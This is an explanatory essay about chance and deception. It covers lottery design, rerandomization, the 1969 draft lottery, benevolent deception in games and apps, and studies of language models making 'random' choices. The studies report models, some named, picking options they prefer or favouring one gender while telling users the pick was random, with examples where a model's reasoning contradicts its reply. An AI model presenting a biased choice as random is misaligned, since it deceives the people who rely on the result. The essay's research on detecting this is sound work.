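A high correlation means that a model's choices follow its ratings closely, but the preferred activity might still win only slightly more often than it should. To measure the size of the bias, Betley and colleagues imagined that each pick is either biased, in which case the preferred activity always wins, or fair, in which case it wins half the time. If *b* is the share of biased picks, the preferred activity wins with probability

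$$p = b + \frac{1-b}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = 2(p - 0.5)$$

Suppose a model picks the preferred activity 65 times out of 100. The formula gives 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.3, or 30 biased picks. The other 70 split evenly, so the preferred activity gets 35 of those plus the 30 biased picks, for a total of 65.

Nobody can tell which 30 picks were biased, so the researchers counted them in the way most favourable to the models. Suppose that in those 65 wins, the model admitted favouring one option 5 times, warned that it couldn't be truly random 10 times, and presented the choice as random 50 times. The method counts all 15 admissions and warnings as biased picks. The other 15 biased picks must then be among the 50 presented as random, so at least 15 of those claims were false.

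This division into biased and fair picks is only a way of counting, because the same 65 wins could come from a model that gives the preferred activity a 65% chance every time. Every claim of an even choice would then be slightly wrong.

### What the models told the user

The models rarely admitted to the bias, even in their reasoning, and usually described the choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness. They admitted it even less often in their replies to the user. Betley and colleagues report that in many cases a model decided in its reasoning to pick a particular activity and then told the user that the pick was random.

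Companies often show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can omit or add things, so the researchers also checked the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 in the test without tools. There, the model mentioned more often that it couldn't be truly random, but it never admitted to favouring an activity.

These results depend on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sorted the texts into categories. It counted short phrases such as "Random pick" as denials of bias, just like explicit claims to have no preference. The friends would draw the same conclusion from either, though treating them alike may seem harsh.

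A warning that an AI can't be "truly random" doesn't correct that conclusion, because it sounds like a technical point about computers and would apply equally to a good random number generator. The friends need to know that the model may have favoured the museum.

### Was the model being kind?

A model that avoids the nightclub might be protecting the friends from an expensive night and a hangover, rather than following its own preferences. To test this, Betley and colleagues had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. For GPT-5.5 without tools, these ratings correlated with the choices almost as strongly as its own preferences did (0.80 compared with 0.82).

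The two sets of ratings are similar, so the researchers calculated how well each predicted the choices after controlling for the other. In the test without tools, the correlations for Claude Opus 4.7 were 0.44 for its own preferences and 0.08 for the user's welfare. For Gemini 3.1 Pro they were 0.39 and 0.03. In a typical case, models gave a slaughterhouse tour with a butchery class a low preference rating and seldom picked it, although they rated it about average for the user's welfare.

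But welfare was the better predictor for Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.35 versus 0.14, and both mattered for GPT-5.5. The researchers say they can't rule out that models were choosing what was best for the user. If so, the motive was better, but the friends had still asked for a random choice and wrongly believed they got one.

### Random choices between men and women

A false claim of randomness matters more when the options are people. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) give the example of a school that has to hire either Mary or James as a maths teacher, with no information about either. Models that have to choose in such cases sometimes say they are answering at random. The researchers checked these claims in ten open-weight models, using five sets of questions about gender.

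They asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and kept the pairs in which both answers contained words suggesting a random choice. They then counted how often the model gave the same answer, such as James, both times. Fair random choices would match in 50% of pairs. A model that always chose James would score 100%, and one that always chose option A would score 0%, because A is James in one version and Mary in the other.

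The score understates how strongly a model favors one option. If the model chooses James 80% of the time regardless of the order, its two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

None of the 50 scores, one for each model on each set of questions, was between 45% and 55%. Forty-five were above 55%, so the model tended to repeat the same answer, and five were below 45%, so position mattered more. One set of questions asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement. Eight of the ten models scored above 85% on it, and Qwen3 30B scored 100%.

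A high score shows that the answers were not random, but it does not show that they favoured one group overall. A model that always chose James as the maths teacher and Mary as the nurse would score 100% while choosing each equally often. The researchers also found the claims by searching for keywords, a method they call brittle. So they ran a second test in which they told the models to answer randomly and measured how often the models chose each group. These are approximate results for the questions about toxic statements.

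| Model | Answered "man", ordinary question | Answered "man", told to answer randomly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 94% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 58% |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that models behave much the same whether or not they are told to answer randomly. This is true of Llama 3.1, which still chose women about 86% of the time in questions about who should get some advantage, but the instruction greatly reduced the bias in GPT-OSS-120B. Without the instruction, GPT-OSS-120B's claims that it had chosen at random were not credible, because it gave the same answer in 99.6% of pairs about toxic statements.

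A school that used Llama 3.1 to choose between equally good candidates might therefore favour one sex while believing it had chosen at random. It would also have little reason to check, because people don't expect reasons behind a random choice.

### Unable, unaware or untruthful

A model that wrongly says it chose at random may have been unable to choose fairly, may not have known that its choice was unfair, or may have known and said otherwise. These failures can occur together, but they have different remedies.

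Inability, which comes largely from training, is the best-documented explanation, but it doesn't account for the results with the clock. All but the smallest of the models Gu and colleagues tested could make a fair choice when given a random number. The models that chose a rule after seeing the time had a usable source of randomness but misused it.

A model may also not know what tipped its choice. Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between pier fishing, which it had rated 53.25, and a trip to a bullfight, which it had rated 15.5. It wrote in its reasoning that secretly biasing the choice would be deceptive. It later noticed that it kept returning to the first option, "which suggests bias", but still picked fishing. The example shows that a model can suspect a bias and fail to correct it, but not how common this is, because Betley and colleagues selected it by hand.

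The evidence that a model is being untruthful is strongest when its reply contradicts its own reasoning. In another hand-picked example, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a sunset drive over a bear hunt. According to the summary of its reasoning, it meant to be open about making a "pseudo-random choice". Its reply instead described flipping "a fair mental coin" that landed tails.

A false reply alone is weaker evidence, because it can be an accident of sampling. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read a factual record, such as an equipment log, and answered a yes-or-no question about it. The researchers measured which answer the model gave the higher probability before the software drew one. Some answers were false even though the model had given the true one the higher probability. When a separate program chose the answers, about 53% were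 false, although the model had given the true answer the higher probability in most cases.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum post of *Value Leakage* objected that a model that denies being biased may be concealing the bias or may have no access to what influenced it. Treutlein agreed that both were possible, and replied that the researchers call a bias covert if a user who believed the model would be misled, whatever the model intended.

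That definition makes sense for protecting users, since the friends are equally misinformed in both cases. But a developer has to know the cause, because each cause needs a different fix. A model that can't choose at random can use an outside random number generator. A model that doesn't know it is biased can learn from published experiments that models like it choose unfairly, and say so, without gaining insight into itself. Untruthful replies are harder to fix. Betley and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to hide a bias if training penalised them for admitting it.

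### An accurate answer to "flip a coin for me"

Without a tool, a model could accurately say, "I can't flip a coin here. I can name a side, but I may favour one, so a real coin would be better if it matters." It shouldn't say which side it favours unless it has evidence, because the bias varies between models and even between languages. It also shouldn't describe a coin spinning in the air unless the user clearly wants some theatre and knows the flip isn't real.

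A model that uses a tool to choose at random should first say what each result means, such as heads for the museum and tails for the beach. It should then make one draw and report the result and its source: "The random number generator gave tails, so it's the beach." If the tool fails and the model has to draw again, it should say so. A model that didn't disclose extra draws could keep drawing until it got heads, then report a genuine result. An app can show the tool's output directly so that users don't have to trust the model's report.

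A model's account of a random choice should claim no more than its information supports. A code tool may start from the same seed each time and repeat its results, and a single draw is often not enough to detect this. In that case, "I used the random number generator" is still accurate, but "both sides had exactly a 50% chance" may not be.

A model that objects to one of the options can also say so. If friends ask it to choose at random between fishing and a bullfight, it can state its objection to the bullfight and then either decline to draw or draw fairly. Either way, the friends would know whether they were getting advice or a random choice.

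## Should lotteries be adjusted to look fair?

A lottery for school places can look rigged, just as a shuffled playlist can. Two children from the same street may both get in, or the winners may all come from one end of the list. Officials who expect complaints may be tempted to draw again until the result looks better. Redrawing may or may not do harm, depending on why they used a lottery.

### Reasons to draw lots

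In his 1990 paper "Fairness", the philosopher John Broome argued that a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they get it, for instance because of need or merit. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) explains his argument with two patients who need the same kidney and are alike in every relevant way. Simply giving the kidney to one of them would override the other's equal claim. Doctors can't divide the kidney, but they can give both patients the same chance of getting it. Broome calls this chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

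Broome thinks fairness is only about how people are treated compared with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that candidates who all get the same amount have been treated with perfect fairness, even if they get "none at all". Throwing the kidney away would be fair in this sense, so a hospital must consider more than fairness.

The political theorist Peter Stone gives a different reason for drawing lots. In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), he writes that lotteries have a "sanitizing effect", because no reasons can influence the result. This keeps out bribes, prejudice and favours to friends, but also good reasons, such as one patient being much sicker than the other. People also defend lotteries as a way to settle ties, treat everyone fairly or remove incentives to cheat. Stone argues in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that these defences all depend on the sanitizing effect.

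Both accounts weigh against redrawing a lottery because the result looks wrong. Redrawing can make the chances unequal, and it lets an official's opinion of the result back into the decision.

### Two places for ten applicants

Suppose a school has two places for ten equally deserving applicants, numbered 1 to 10. There are 45 possible pairs of winners. Each applicant belongs to nine of them, so each has a 1 in 5 chance of a place. The school thinks adjacent numbers, such as 4 and 5, will look rigged, so it draws again whenever they come up. Nine of the 45 pairs are adjacent, which leaves 36.

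| Applicant | Pairs before | Pairs rejected | Pairs left | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 in 36 (22.2%) |
| 2 to 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 in 36 (19.4%) |

Applicants 1 and 10 gain because they have only one neighbour on the list. The difference is small, but the rule can matter greatly to some families. If twins apply together and get numbers 4 and 5, their chance of both getting in falls from 1 in 45 to zero.

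The school could make the individual chances equal again by treating 10 and 1 as neighbours too. That would leave 35 pairs, with each applicant in seven of them, so everyone would have a 1 in 5 chance. The school could then truthfully say that every child had the same chance, but the twins still couldn't both get in.

Handing out the numbers at random after applications close would solve the twins' problem. Any two children would then be equally likely to get adjacent numbers, so the rule wouldn't favour anyone in advance. But the rule would still achieve only a more random-looking list of winners. And if the children learned their numbers before the draw, those with 1 and 10 would know they had an advantage.

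### Open adjustments

A school can have good reasons to adjust a lottery. In a stratified draw, the organisers divide applicants into groups and draw separately from each. Suppose 60 applicants from the north of a town and 40 from the south want ten places. A single draw gives the south two places or fewer about 15% of the time. If the school instead draws six from the north and four from the south, each applicant still has a 1 in 10 chance, and each area gets places in proportion to its number of applicants. Thomas, Roope and colleagues note that some places in the United States used lotteries to distribute vaccines within priority groups during the COVID-19 pandemic.

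Organisers can also give some people better odds. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) mentions that some US authorities did this when allocating emergency rent assistance during the pandemic, favouring residents of neighbourhoods that scored high on an index of social vulnerability. Some school lotteries give priority to children in foster care.

A lottery can also give extra entries to people who have lost before. If five newcomers have one ticket each and five earlier losers have two each, there are 15 tickets. For a single place, a newcomer has a 6.7% chance and an earlier loser 13.3%. Losing therefore makes a later win more likely, which British rules forbid in gambling games. But the applicants aren't paying for each attempt, and a long wait can strengthen someone's claim to a place. One drawback is that people may start applying before they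 need a place, just to collect tickets.

The organisers can publish the reason for each of these adjustments before the draw, and applicants can dispute it. The school that rejects adjacent numbers could publish its rule too, but it would struggle to explain why applicant 5 deserves a lower chance than applicant 1.

### Redrawing in clinical trials

Medical researchers sometimes have good reason to reject a draw, such as when it puts most of the older patients in one group. Morgan and Rubin let them draw again if they set the rule for rejecting draws beforehand and account for it in the analysis. According to *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments* (2016), Morgan and Rubin suggest measuring imbalance by the Mahalanobis distance, which combines the differences between the groups in all the patients' traits into one number and accounts for correlated traits,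 such as height and weight.

Suppose a trial has four patients, aged 30, 40, 50 and 60, and two of them will get a new drug. There are six possible draws. The researchers reject any draw in which the average ages of the two groups differ by more than ten years. This rules out the two draws that separate the two youngest patients from the two oldest. Each patient gets the drug in two of the remaining four draws, so everyone still has a 50% chance, but the analysis has to change to account for the excluded draws.

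Now suppose the patients aged 30 and 60 get the drug and recover fastest. If the drug does nothing, the draw had a 1 in 4 chance of picking the two fastest patients. Researchers who forgot about their rule would calculate 1 in 6 and think the evidence for the drug was stronger than it is. But if younger patients recover faster anyway, the researchers may underestimate the evidence, because they are comparing their result with lopsided draws that the rule had already excluded.

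*Rerandomization with Diminishing Covariate Imbalance and Diverging Number of Covariates* (2021) notes that people often ignore the redrawing in their analysis. Fixing the rule in advance is therefore not enough.

Balancing age makes these researchers' trial more informative because age can affect how fast a patient recovers. The school can't justify its adjustment the same way, because an applicant's place on a numbered list has no effect on anything the school cares about.

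### The 1969 draft lottery

Sometimes a lottery looks unfair because it is. On 1 December 1969, the United States drew birthdays to decide which young men to draft first during the Vietnam War. President Nixon had signed the order for a random selection only five days earlier, according to Fienberg's *Randomization and Social Affairs* (1971).

Officials put each birthday in a capsule. *Nonrandom Risk*, an article about the draft lottery, explains that they loaded the capsules into a box month by month, from January to December, and didn't mix them enough to undo that order. They later poured the capsules into a bowl, and the people drawing them mostly took them from the top. Men born late in the year got more than their share of low numbers, so they were more likely to be drafted.

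By 16 December, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had analysed the results and complained. One of them, Jay Kunin, said that officials had forgotten to mix the capsules, according to *M.I.T. Students Claim Poor Shuffling Brought Unfair Order to Draft Lottery* (1969). In January, the New York Times published a long article on the problem, including a chart of the average number for each month.

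The students had a much better case than a listener who hears three songs in a row by one artist. The pattern ran through the whole year, and the way officials had loaded the box explained it. Anyone could also have a computer assign the numbers to birthdays at random thousands of times and count how often the later months did as badly as in the real draw. If they almost never did, chance would be a poor explanation.

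The right remedy was better mixing. Redrawing until the monthly averages looked even would have hidden the evidence of the fault without giving every birthday the same chance.

### Draws that anyone can check

The 1969 draw took place in public, but people who watched the capsules come out of the bowl couldn't tell how well officials had mixed them. A school can make its lottery easier to check by using a number that it doesn't control:

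1. It publishes the final list of applicants, with codes instead of names, and the exact rule for turning a number into winners.
2. It announces which future number it will use, for example the first one that a public randomness service issues after noon on a certain day. The service that NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder announced in 2025 would be suitable.
3. When the number comes out, the school applies the rule. Anyone else can do the same and compare the result.

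With ten applicants and two places, the school could list the 45 possible pairs in a fixed order and use a random number from 0 to 999. It would assign 22 numbers to each pair, using up 0 to 989. If the number was 990 or higher, the school would take the next random number. This is also a redraw, but it's harmless because those ten numbers don't correspond to any winners.

The order of the steps matters. An official who could see two days' numbers before choosing between them could raise a favoured applicant's chance from 20% to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. One who already knew the number could arrange the list so that the applicant was selected.

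Checking the draw doesn't show that the list of entrants was fair. Johnson and Zhang point out that complicated screening can keep disadvantaged people from entering a lottery, and a random draw can't correct that exclusion.

### Fair, but not acceptable

Many people dislike lotteries for important decisions even when they don't suspect cheating. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes an experiment in which 119 Dutch students read about two victims of a car crash, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who had caused it. The hospital had room for only one of them in intensive care. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59% said the reasons to save either person were equally strong. But only 17% of those asked to choose what to do wanted to toss a coin.

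The wording made a large difference. In a later experiment with the same story, 30% were willing to toss a coin, 67% to "use a random device", and 78% to give both victims an equal chance, which a coin toss would do. The students didn't seem to think a coin was biased. When other participants compared four ways of leaving the decision to chance, they most often named the coin as the fairest.

People objected less to a coin toss when little was at stake. About half were willing to use one to choose between a play and a concert. They also objected less when they had reason to distrust the person deciding. In a story about two patients who needed a kidney, people rated the coin toss 3.7 out of 10 for acceptability on average, but 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. This fits Stone's account, in which a lottery is most useful when bad reasons might otherwise decide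 the matter.

Johnson and Zhang found a similar dislike of lotteries in a survey of 4,378 current and former parents of US schoolchildren. The parents read about a school district without enough tutors for every student who needed one. Each parent compared two ways of choosing who would get a tutor. One was an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat a year, and the other was one of four alternatives. Among parents whose alternative was a weighted lottery, 81% thought the algorithm was fairer. The figures for the other alternatives, such as leaving the choice to school counsellors, were between 54% and 61%. Parents mainly worried that a lottery would give tutors to students who didn't need them.

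The parents' worry is reasonable, because the students in the survey didn't all need help equally. The result is weaker evidence of how parents would choose between students with the same need. Their support for the algorithm also wasn't firm, since most of those who had thought it fairer turned against it after reading that it overlooked children who had often moved between schools.

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, studied a situation closer to a tie, in which two equally accurate AI models disagree about a person, such as whether to offer them a job interview. The researchers asked 358 people in the United States to compare ways of settling such disagreements, two at a time. When it was an option, people chose a human expert 80% of the time and a random choice only 28% of the time. They disliked random choices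 somewhat less for rewards than for punishments, and some suggested them unprompted for airline upgrades.

Hiding adjacent numbers would not satisfy these people, because they object to leaving the decision to chance, however random the result looks. An organiser would do better to explain why the applicants' claims are equal and whose favouritism the lottery is meant to prevent.

### Should algorithms draw lots?

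Jain and colleagues think that many decisions now left to algorithms should involve a lottery. Employers, for instance, often use software to score applicants and then interview those with the highest scores. Someone just below the cut-off has no chance at all, although their claim may be almost as strong as that of someone just above it. Following Broome, Jain and colleagues propose giving each person a chance in proportion to their claim:

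$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the strength of person *i*'s claim. If three people with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 compete for one place, their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%.

Their second argument is that the scores are uncertain, and the same mistakes can hurt a person's chances with several employers. More than 60% of the 100 largest US companies use the same supplier of hiring software. Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75 applicants get no interviews. If each employer drew names at random, about 32 applicants (100 × 0.75⁴) would get none. With a weighted lottery, the number would be between 32 and 75.

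The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that in Broome's weighted lotteries, a person with a very weak claim might win. If a medicine could save either one patient's life or another patient's finger, it would be terrible if the second patient won the draw. Jain and colleagues accept this and suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and fills the rest by drawing from people near the cut-off. With 200 applicants for 50 places, the top 25 might get in automatically while the next 50 enter a draw for the other 25.

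They tested this version on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, aiming to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When three kinds of model picked the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of them did stay unemployed that long. The partial lottery lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points. The models were not good at telling people near the cut-off apart, so drawing lots among them made little difference.

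Other critics say nobody can measure claims precisely enough to set the weights. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation has this problem. Their reply is only partly convincing, because ranking people requires knowing only who has the stronger claim, while weighting a lottery also requires knowing how much stronger it is. An equal draw among people near the cut-off would avoid most of this problem.

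Lotteries can also discourage cheating, according to *Improving on a Lottery* (2025). If everyone with a score of 70 or more gets a place, someone with 69 has a strong incentive to exaggerate. If the chance of a place instead rises steadily from zero at 60 to 100% at 80, an extra point raises it by only five percentage points.

An employer that adopted such a scheme should not use a language model for the draw. The models that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested didn't choose randomly between men and women, even when their output described the choice as random.

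The survey by Meyer and colleagues suggests that many applicants would rather have a person decide. Jain and colleagues don't accept the variation in people's judgments as a substitute for a lottery, because human biases often lead people to reject the same groups repeatedly. They also don't want lotteries for every decision. Drawing lots for court verdicts would be unfair, for example, because a court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, not which defendants have the strongest claim to go free.

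## When is adjusting chance good design and when is it deception?

A school that redraws its lottery until the result looks fair does much the same thing as a music player that generates several song orders and plays the best one. Most people would object to the school but not to the music player. The method alone therefore can't make an adjustment deceptive. What people believe about the odds, and who led them to believe it, also matter.

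### What counts as deception

Deceiving people means giving them a false belief or keeping them in one they already have. This doesn't require a false statement. Universal's slot machines never displayed any odds, but they showed so many jackpot symbols on the payline that a player who counted them would overestimate the chance of winning. Withholding information can also be deceptive. *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception*, a study of online communication by Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues, adopts a definition that covers selective disclosure as well as false information. Nexon's silence about the worse odds in MapleStory would count as deception under that definition.

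A design isn't deceptive just because it causes a false belief. Spotify's original shuffle led many listeners to think, wrongly, that it was rigged, but Spotify hadn't deceived them. It had accurately called the feature a shuffle, and the mistake came from the listeners' own idea of chance.

People disagree about whether deception has to be intended. "The Intent to Deceive", a 1977 article by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, treats intention as central, and people usually use the word "deception" that way too. For example, a weather forecaster who makes an honest mistake hasn't deceived anyone. Calling someone deceptive is an accusation, which seems unfair if they didn't mean to deceive.

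The best reason to leave intention out of the definition of deception is that the victim is equally misinformed whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. US consumer law doesn't require intent. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Betley and colleagues likewise call a model's bias covert if a user who believed what the model said would be misled.

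Both sides have a point, because intention matters for blame and the effect on users determines whether something needs fixing. An unintended effect can also become intentional. A company may not know at first that its chatbot favours heads, but if it has read the published experiments and still lets the chatbot describe its flips as fair, it does so by choice.

### The case for benevolent deception

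The industrial designer Dieter Rams made "good design is honest" one of his ten principles in the 1970s. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) reply in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* that designers deceive people all the time, sometimes for good reasons. They complain that researchers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the positive uses of deception. They define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer.

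Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes several deceptions, some of them from the hundreds of examples that Adar has collected. When early electronic telephone exchanges misdialled, they put the call through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed the mistake was their own, hung up and tried again. Signs at amusement parks overstate the waiting time to make visitors less anxious. Researchers have tested rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, to help the patient overcome a learned sense of weakness.

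The most sympathetic example is a bus stop outside a care home in Düsseldorf where no bus ever stops. Residents with dementia who wander off trying to get home see the sign and wait there. After a while, someone gently invites them back inside. Without it, they might get lost in the city, and the police would have to search for them.

XCOM's hidden adjustments to the odds fit the definition well because they help players win and keep them playing, which also benefits the studio. A defender could add that players buy a game to enjoy themselves, and that film audiences don't object to sets with no rooms behind the doors.

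One objection is that the designer, who is rarely impartial, decides what benefits the user. Universal could have argued that near misses make slot machines more exciting. Outsiders cannot check such a claim if the definition depends on the designer's aims. Pacific Standard notes that the idea of benevolent deception comes from medicine, where doctors also know far more than the people they deceive, and that people who find out may resent it.

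Another drawback in the telephone example is that callers who blame themselves don't report the fault, so the company hears fewer complaints than it should. A biased chatbot avoids complaints in the same way, because friends who think they lost a fair coin toss see no reason to complain.

Many of these deceptions also have an honest substitute. Pacific Standard mentions personal trainers who cover the treadmill's display so that their clients run faster than they thought they could. Those clients know their speed is hidden, whereas the robot gives the patient a false number. A game can likewise show no percentage, as Solomon chose to do in Midnight Suns, or raise the chance to hit and display the higher figure.

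An explanation can't replace the fake bus stop, because someone with severe dementia may not be able to remember or use one. People who play strategy games or enter lotteries can understand an explanation, so the bus stop is a poor guide to adjusting chance, even though it is the most appealing example of benevolent deception.

### Six questions about an adjustment

Six questions separate most of the cases:

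1. What did the company or organiser claim about the odds, in words or by what it showed?
2. Do people rely on those odds to decide something?
3. Who gains from the adjustment?
4. Does anyone else lose by it?
5. Do people know about it, and can they switch it off?
6. Would they object if they found out?

Adjusting chance isn't deceptive if nobody has a false belief about the odds, although it may still be unfair. If people do have a false belief, the harm depends mostly on how much they rely on it and on who loses.

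The last question is a check on the others, since designers tend to judge their own work generously. But people also object to things they have misunderstood, as listeners did with a perfectly fair shuffle. It is better to ask what people would say once they understood both the adjustment and the unadjusted odds.

The table applies the questions to five cases. The last case is hypothetical. A city has two flats to give away, and ten households apply, six from the north side and four from the south. Officials secretly redraw until each side has one winner, because two winners from the same side would look suspicious.

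| | Spotify's Fewer Repeats | XCOM's boosted hit chance | Universal's slot machines | Chatbot's coin flip without a tool | Housing lottery with secret redraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The songs play in a shuffled order | A shot has the displayed chance | Jackpot symbols come up often | Heads and tails are equally likely | Every household has the same chance |
| Reliance on the odds | Almost none | Players plan moves around them | Gamblers stake money on them | People settle a dispute by them | Households may get a home or not |
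| Who gains | Listener and company | Player and studio | Manufacturer and casino, if anyone | Whoever the bias favours | South side, and officials who avoid complaints |
| Who else loses | Practically nobody | Nobody in a single-player game | Gamblers | The other person | North side |
| Known and optional | Yes, in the settings | Not disclosed in the game, but absent on harder settings | No | Rarely disclosed | No |
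| Likely objection | Little | Some players | Most gamblers | The person who lost | Most households |
| Verdict | Good design | Mild deception, easy to avoid | Deception | Deception, perhaps unintended | Deception, and unfair |

A fair draw would give each household a 20% chance. With the redraws, each northern household has a 1 in 6 chance (16.7%) and each southern one a 1 in 4 chance (25%). If the officials published their rule, they would no longer deceive anyone, but the northern households would still have worse odds for no good reason. Likewise, if a casino disclosed that its slot machines became more likely to pay out after losses, it would deceive nobody, but it would still give losing customers a reason to keep playing.

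The XCOM verdict is the most debatable. Nobody loses money, and the hidden adjustment helps the player. But players plan around the false number, and those who later move to a harder setting have learned the wrong odds. The studio could have given players the same help without showing a false number, so kindness alone doesn't justify the deception. The verdict would be harsher in a two-player game, where secretly helping one player hurts the other.

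### What does a shuffle button promise?

Shuffling a deck of cards is meant to make every order equally likely, and people who know this can fairly expect the same of a shuffle button. Spotify used a uniform shuffle at first and considered it the correct one. If "shuffle" means a uniform order, Fewer Repeats is not a shuffle, even though it keeps the name.

But a word means what its users understand by it. Few of the listeners Presti and colleagues surveyed gave answers that fit a uniform shuffle, and even those who asked for pure randomness mostly wanted the artists to vary. This suggests that spreading the artists out comes closer than a uniform shuffle to what most listeners think they are getting.

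In practice, whether adjusting chance is deceptive depends on the setting. An online card game that spread out the aces would cheat its players, because they bet on the assumption that every order is equally likely. Few people bet on the order of a playlist, but a listener who presses shuffle can still reasonably expect the company not to favour songs for its own benefit. If the company moved songs forward because a record label had paid it to, it would be deceiving listeners even if the order looked random.

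A clear label removes most of the remaining doubt about whether an adjustment is deceptive. Spotify calls its uniform mode Standard and the adjusted one Fewer Repeats, so listeners who look in the settings can tell what each one is for. Many will never look, but this does little harm when only the order of songs is affected.

### Does catering to the gambler's fallacy strengthen it?

People who see only adjusted output might come to believe that runs are rare. Suppose someone is undecided about whether a random sequence of two outcomes switches between them 50% or 60% of the time. Each switch they see multiplies the odds in favour of 60% over 50% by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each repeat multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

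A fair coin gives equal numbers of switches and repeats on average. Each pair of them multiplies the odds by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the evidence slowly favours the correct idea. It reaches 20 to 1 after about 150 flips. Now suppose a designer has adjusted the output so that it does switch 60% of the time. Ten typical steps contain six switches and four repeats, and they multiply the odds by

$$1.2^6 \times 0.8^4 \approx 1.22$$

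After about 150 steps, the evidence favours the wrong idea by 20 to 1. A perfectly rational observer would learn something false from adjusted output about as fast as they would learn the truth from a fair coin.

Real people learn less efficiently, but Farmer and colleagues found that seeing 200 fair flips in long blocks changed what people expected. They didn't test adjusted sequences, so the idea that these would strengthen the fallacy is only a plausible guess.

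Laplace described the gambler's fallacy among lottery players two centuries ago, so music players certainly didn't create it. A playlist also looks so unlike a series of coin tosses that listeners may never connect the two. Games are more likely to teach people false ideas about chance, because they show a percentage and then the outcome hundreds of times.

The calculation assumes that the observer believes the output is purely random. Someone who knows that software spread the songs out has no reason to draw conclusions about coins from their order. Telling people about the adjustment therefore protects their understanding of chance, even if they don't want to turn it off.

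### Is it better to explain chance than to bend it?

Explaining runs to listeners has one clear advantage over spreading songs more evenly. A listener who learns how often fair shuffles contain runs can use the lesson elsewhere, for instance in a casino.

People can learn this from statistics lessons, as in the 1986 study that Griffiths and colleagues cite, and to some extent just from watching long series of flips.

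But knowing the right answer doesn't always change what people do. Most of the participants who bet on tails after five heads also said heads and tails were equally likely. In a study published in 2006, Robert Williams and Dennis Connolly taught university students the mathematics of gambling. Six months later, these students were better at calculating odds and less prone to gambling fallacies than students who hadn't had the lessons, but they didn't gamble any less. Solomon understood XCOM's odds better than almost anyone, and he was still infuriated when his shots missed.

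Explaining how the randomness works is most effective against false accusations, such as that a game is rigged. It can do little about boredom or disappointment. It also won't reach everyone, because few people read an explanation before they press a button.

A game can also keep a record of players' shots so they can check the odds. Suppose a player has taken 40 shots at a displayed 75%. If the number is accurate, about 30 should have hit. If the actual chance is 90%, about 36 should have hit, and a true 75% chance would produce 36 or more hits only about 1.6% of the time. Such a record would soon show players whether the game is honest, so a studio's hesitation to show it probably answers the sixth question.

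These options can be combined. Spotify can spread out songs for people who like variety and still explain to anyone who complains about the Standard mode that runs are normal.

### Does disclosure spoil the effect?

An adjustment that changes what happens should still work when people know about it. A listener who is tired of hearing the same songs will hear fewer repeats even if they know how the software chose the order. Jobs told people that Apple's Smart Shuffle was less random.

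Disclosure is more likely to undermine adjustments that work by changing what people believe, such as displaying a lower chance to hit so that misses are easier to accept. The pleasure of beating long odds also depends on believing them. If a game told players before each shot that their true chance was higher, displaying the lower figure would serve little purpose.

Even effects that seem to depend on belief can sometimes persist after disclosure. In 2010, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues reported giving placebo pills to people with irritable bowel syndrome and telling them that the pills contained no medicine. After three weeks, 59% of these patients reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who got no pills. But the researchers had also told the patients that placebos can have powerful effects. The comparison with games is loose, because a player who misses an important shot gets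 no such encouragement.

A game could disclose adjusted odds in advance instead of at each draw, by stating on its difficulty menu that the easier settings give players better odds than the screen shows. Players could then choose one of those settings and forget about it. Some would feel that the notice had ruined their victories, but it would be better to offer them another setting than to keep everyone uninformed, since these are the players who would most object to the secret.

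### What developers ask of their models

The honesty rules that companies have written for their chatbots leave little room for inventing the result of a coin toss.

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One of them is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For a coin toss, that includes whether the model used a random number generator and any uncertainty about whether its own pick was equally likely to be heads or tails.

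Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, so the older text is still a useful guide to how OpenAI thinks about hard cases. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead users or third parties, either by making intentionally untrue statements, including white lies, or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding.

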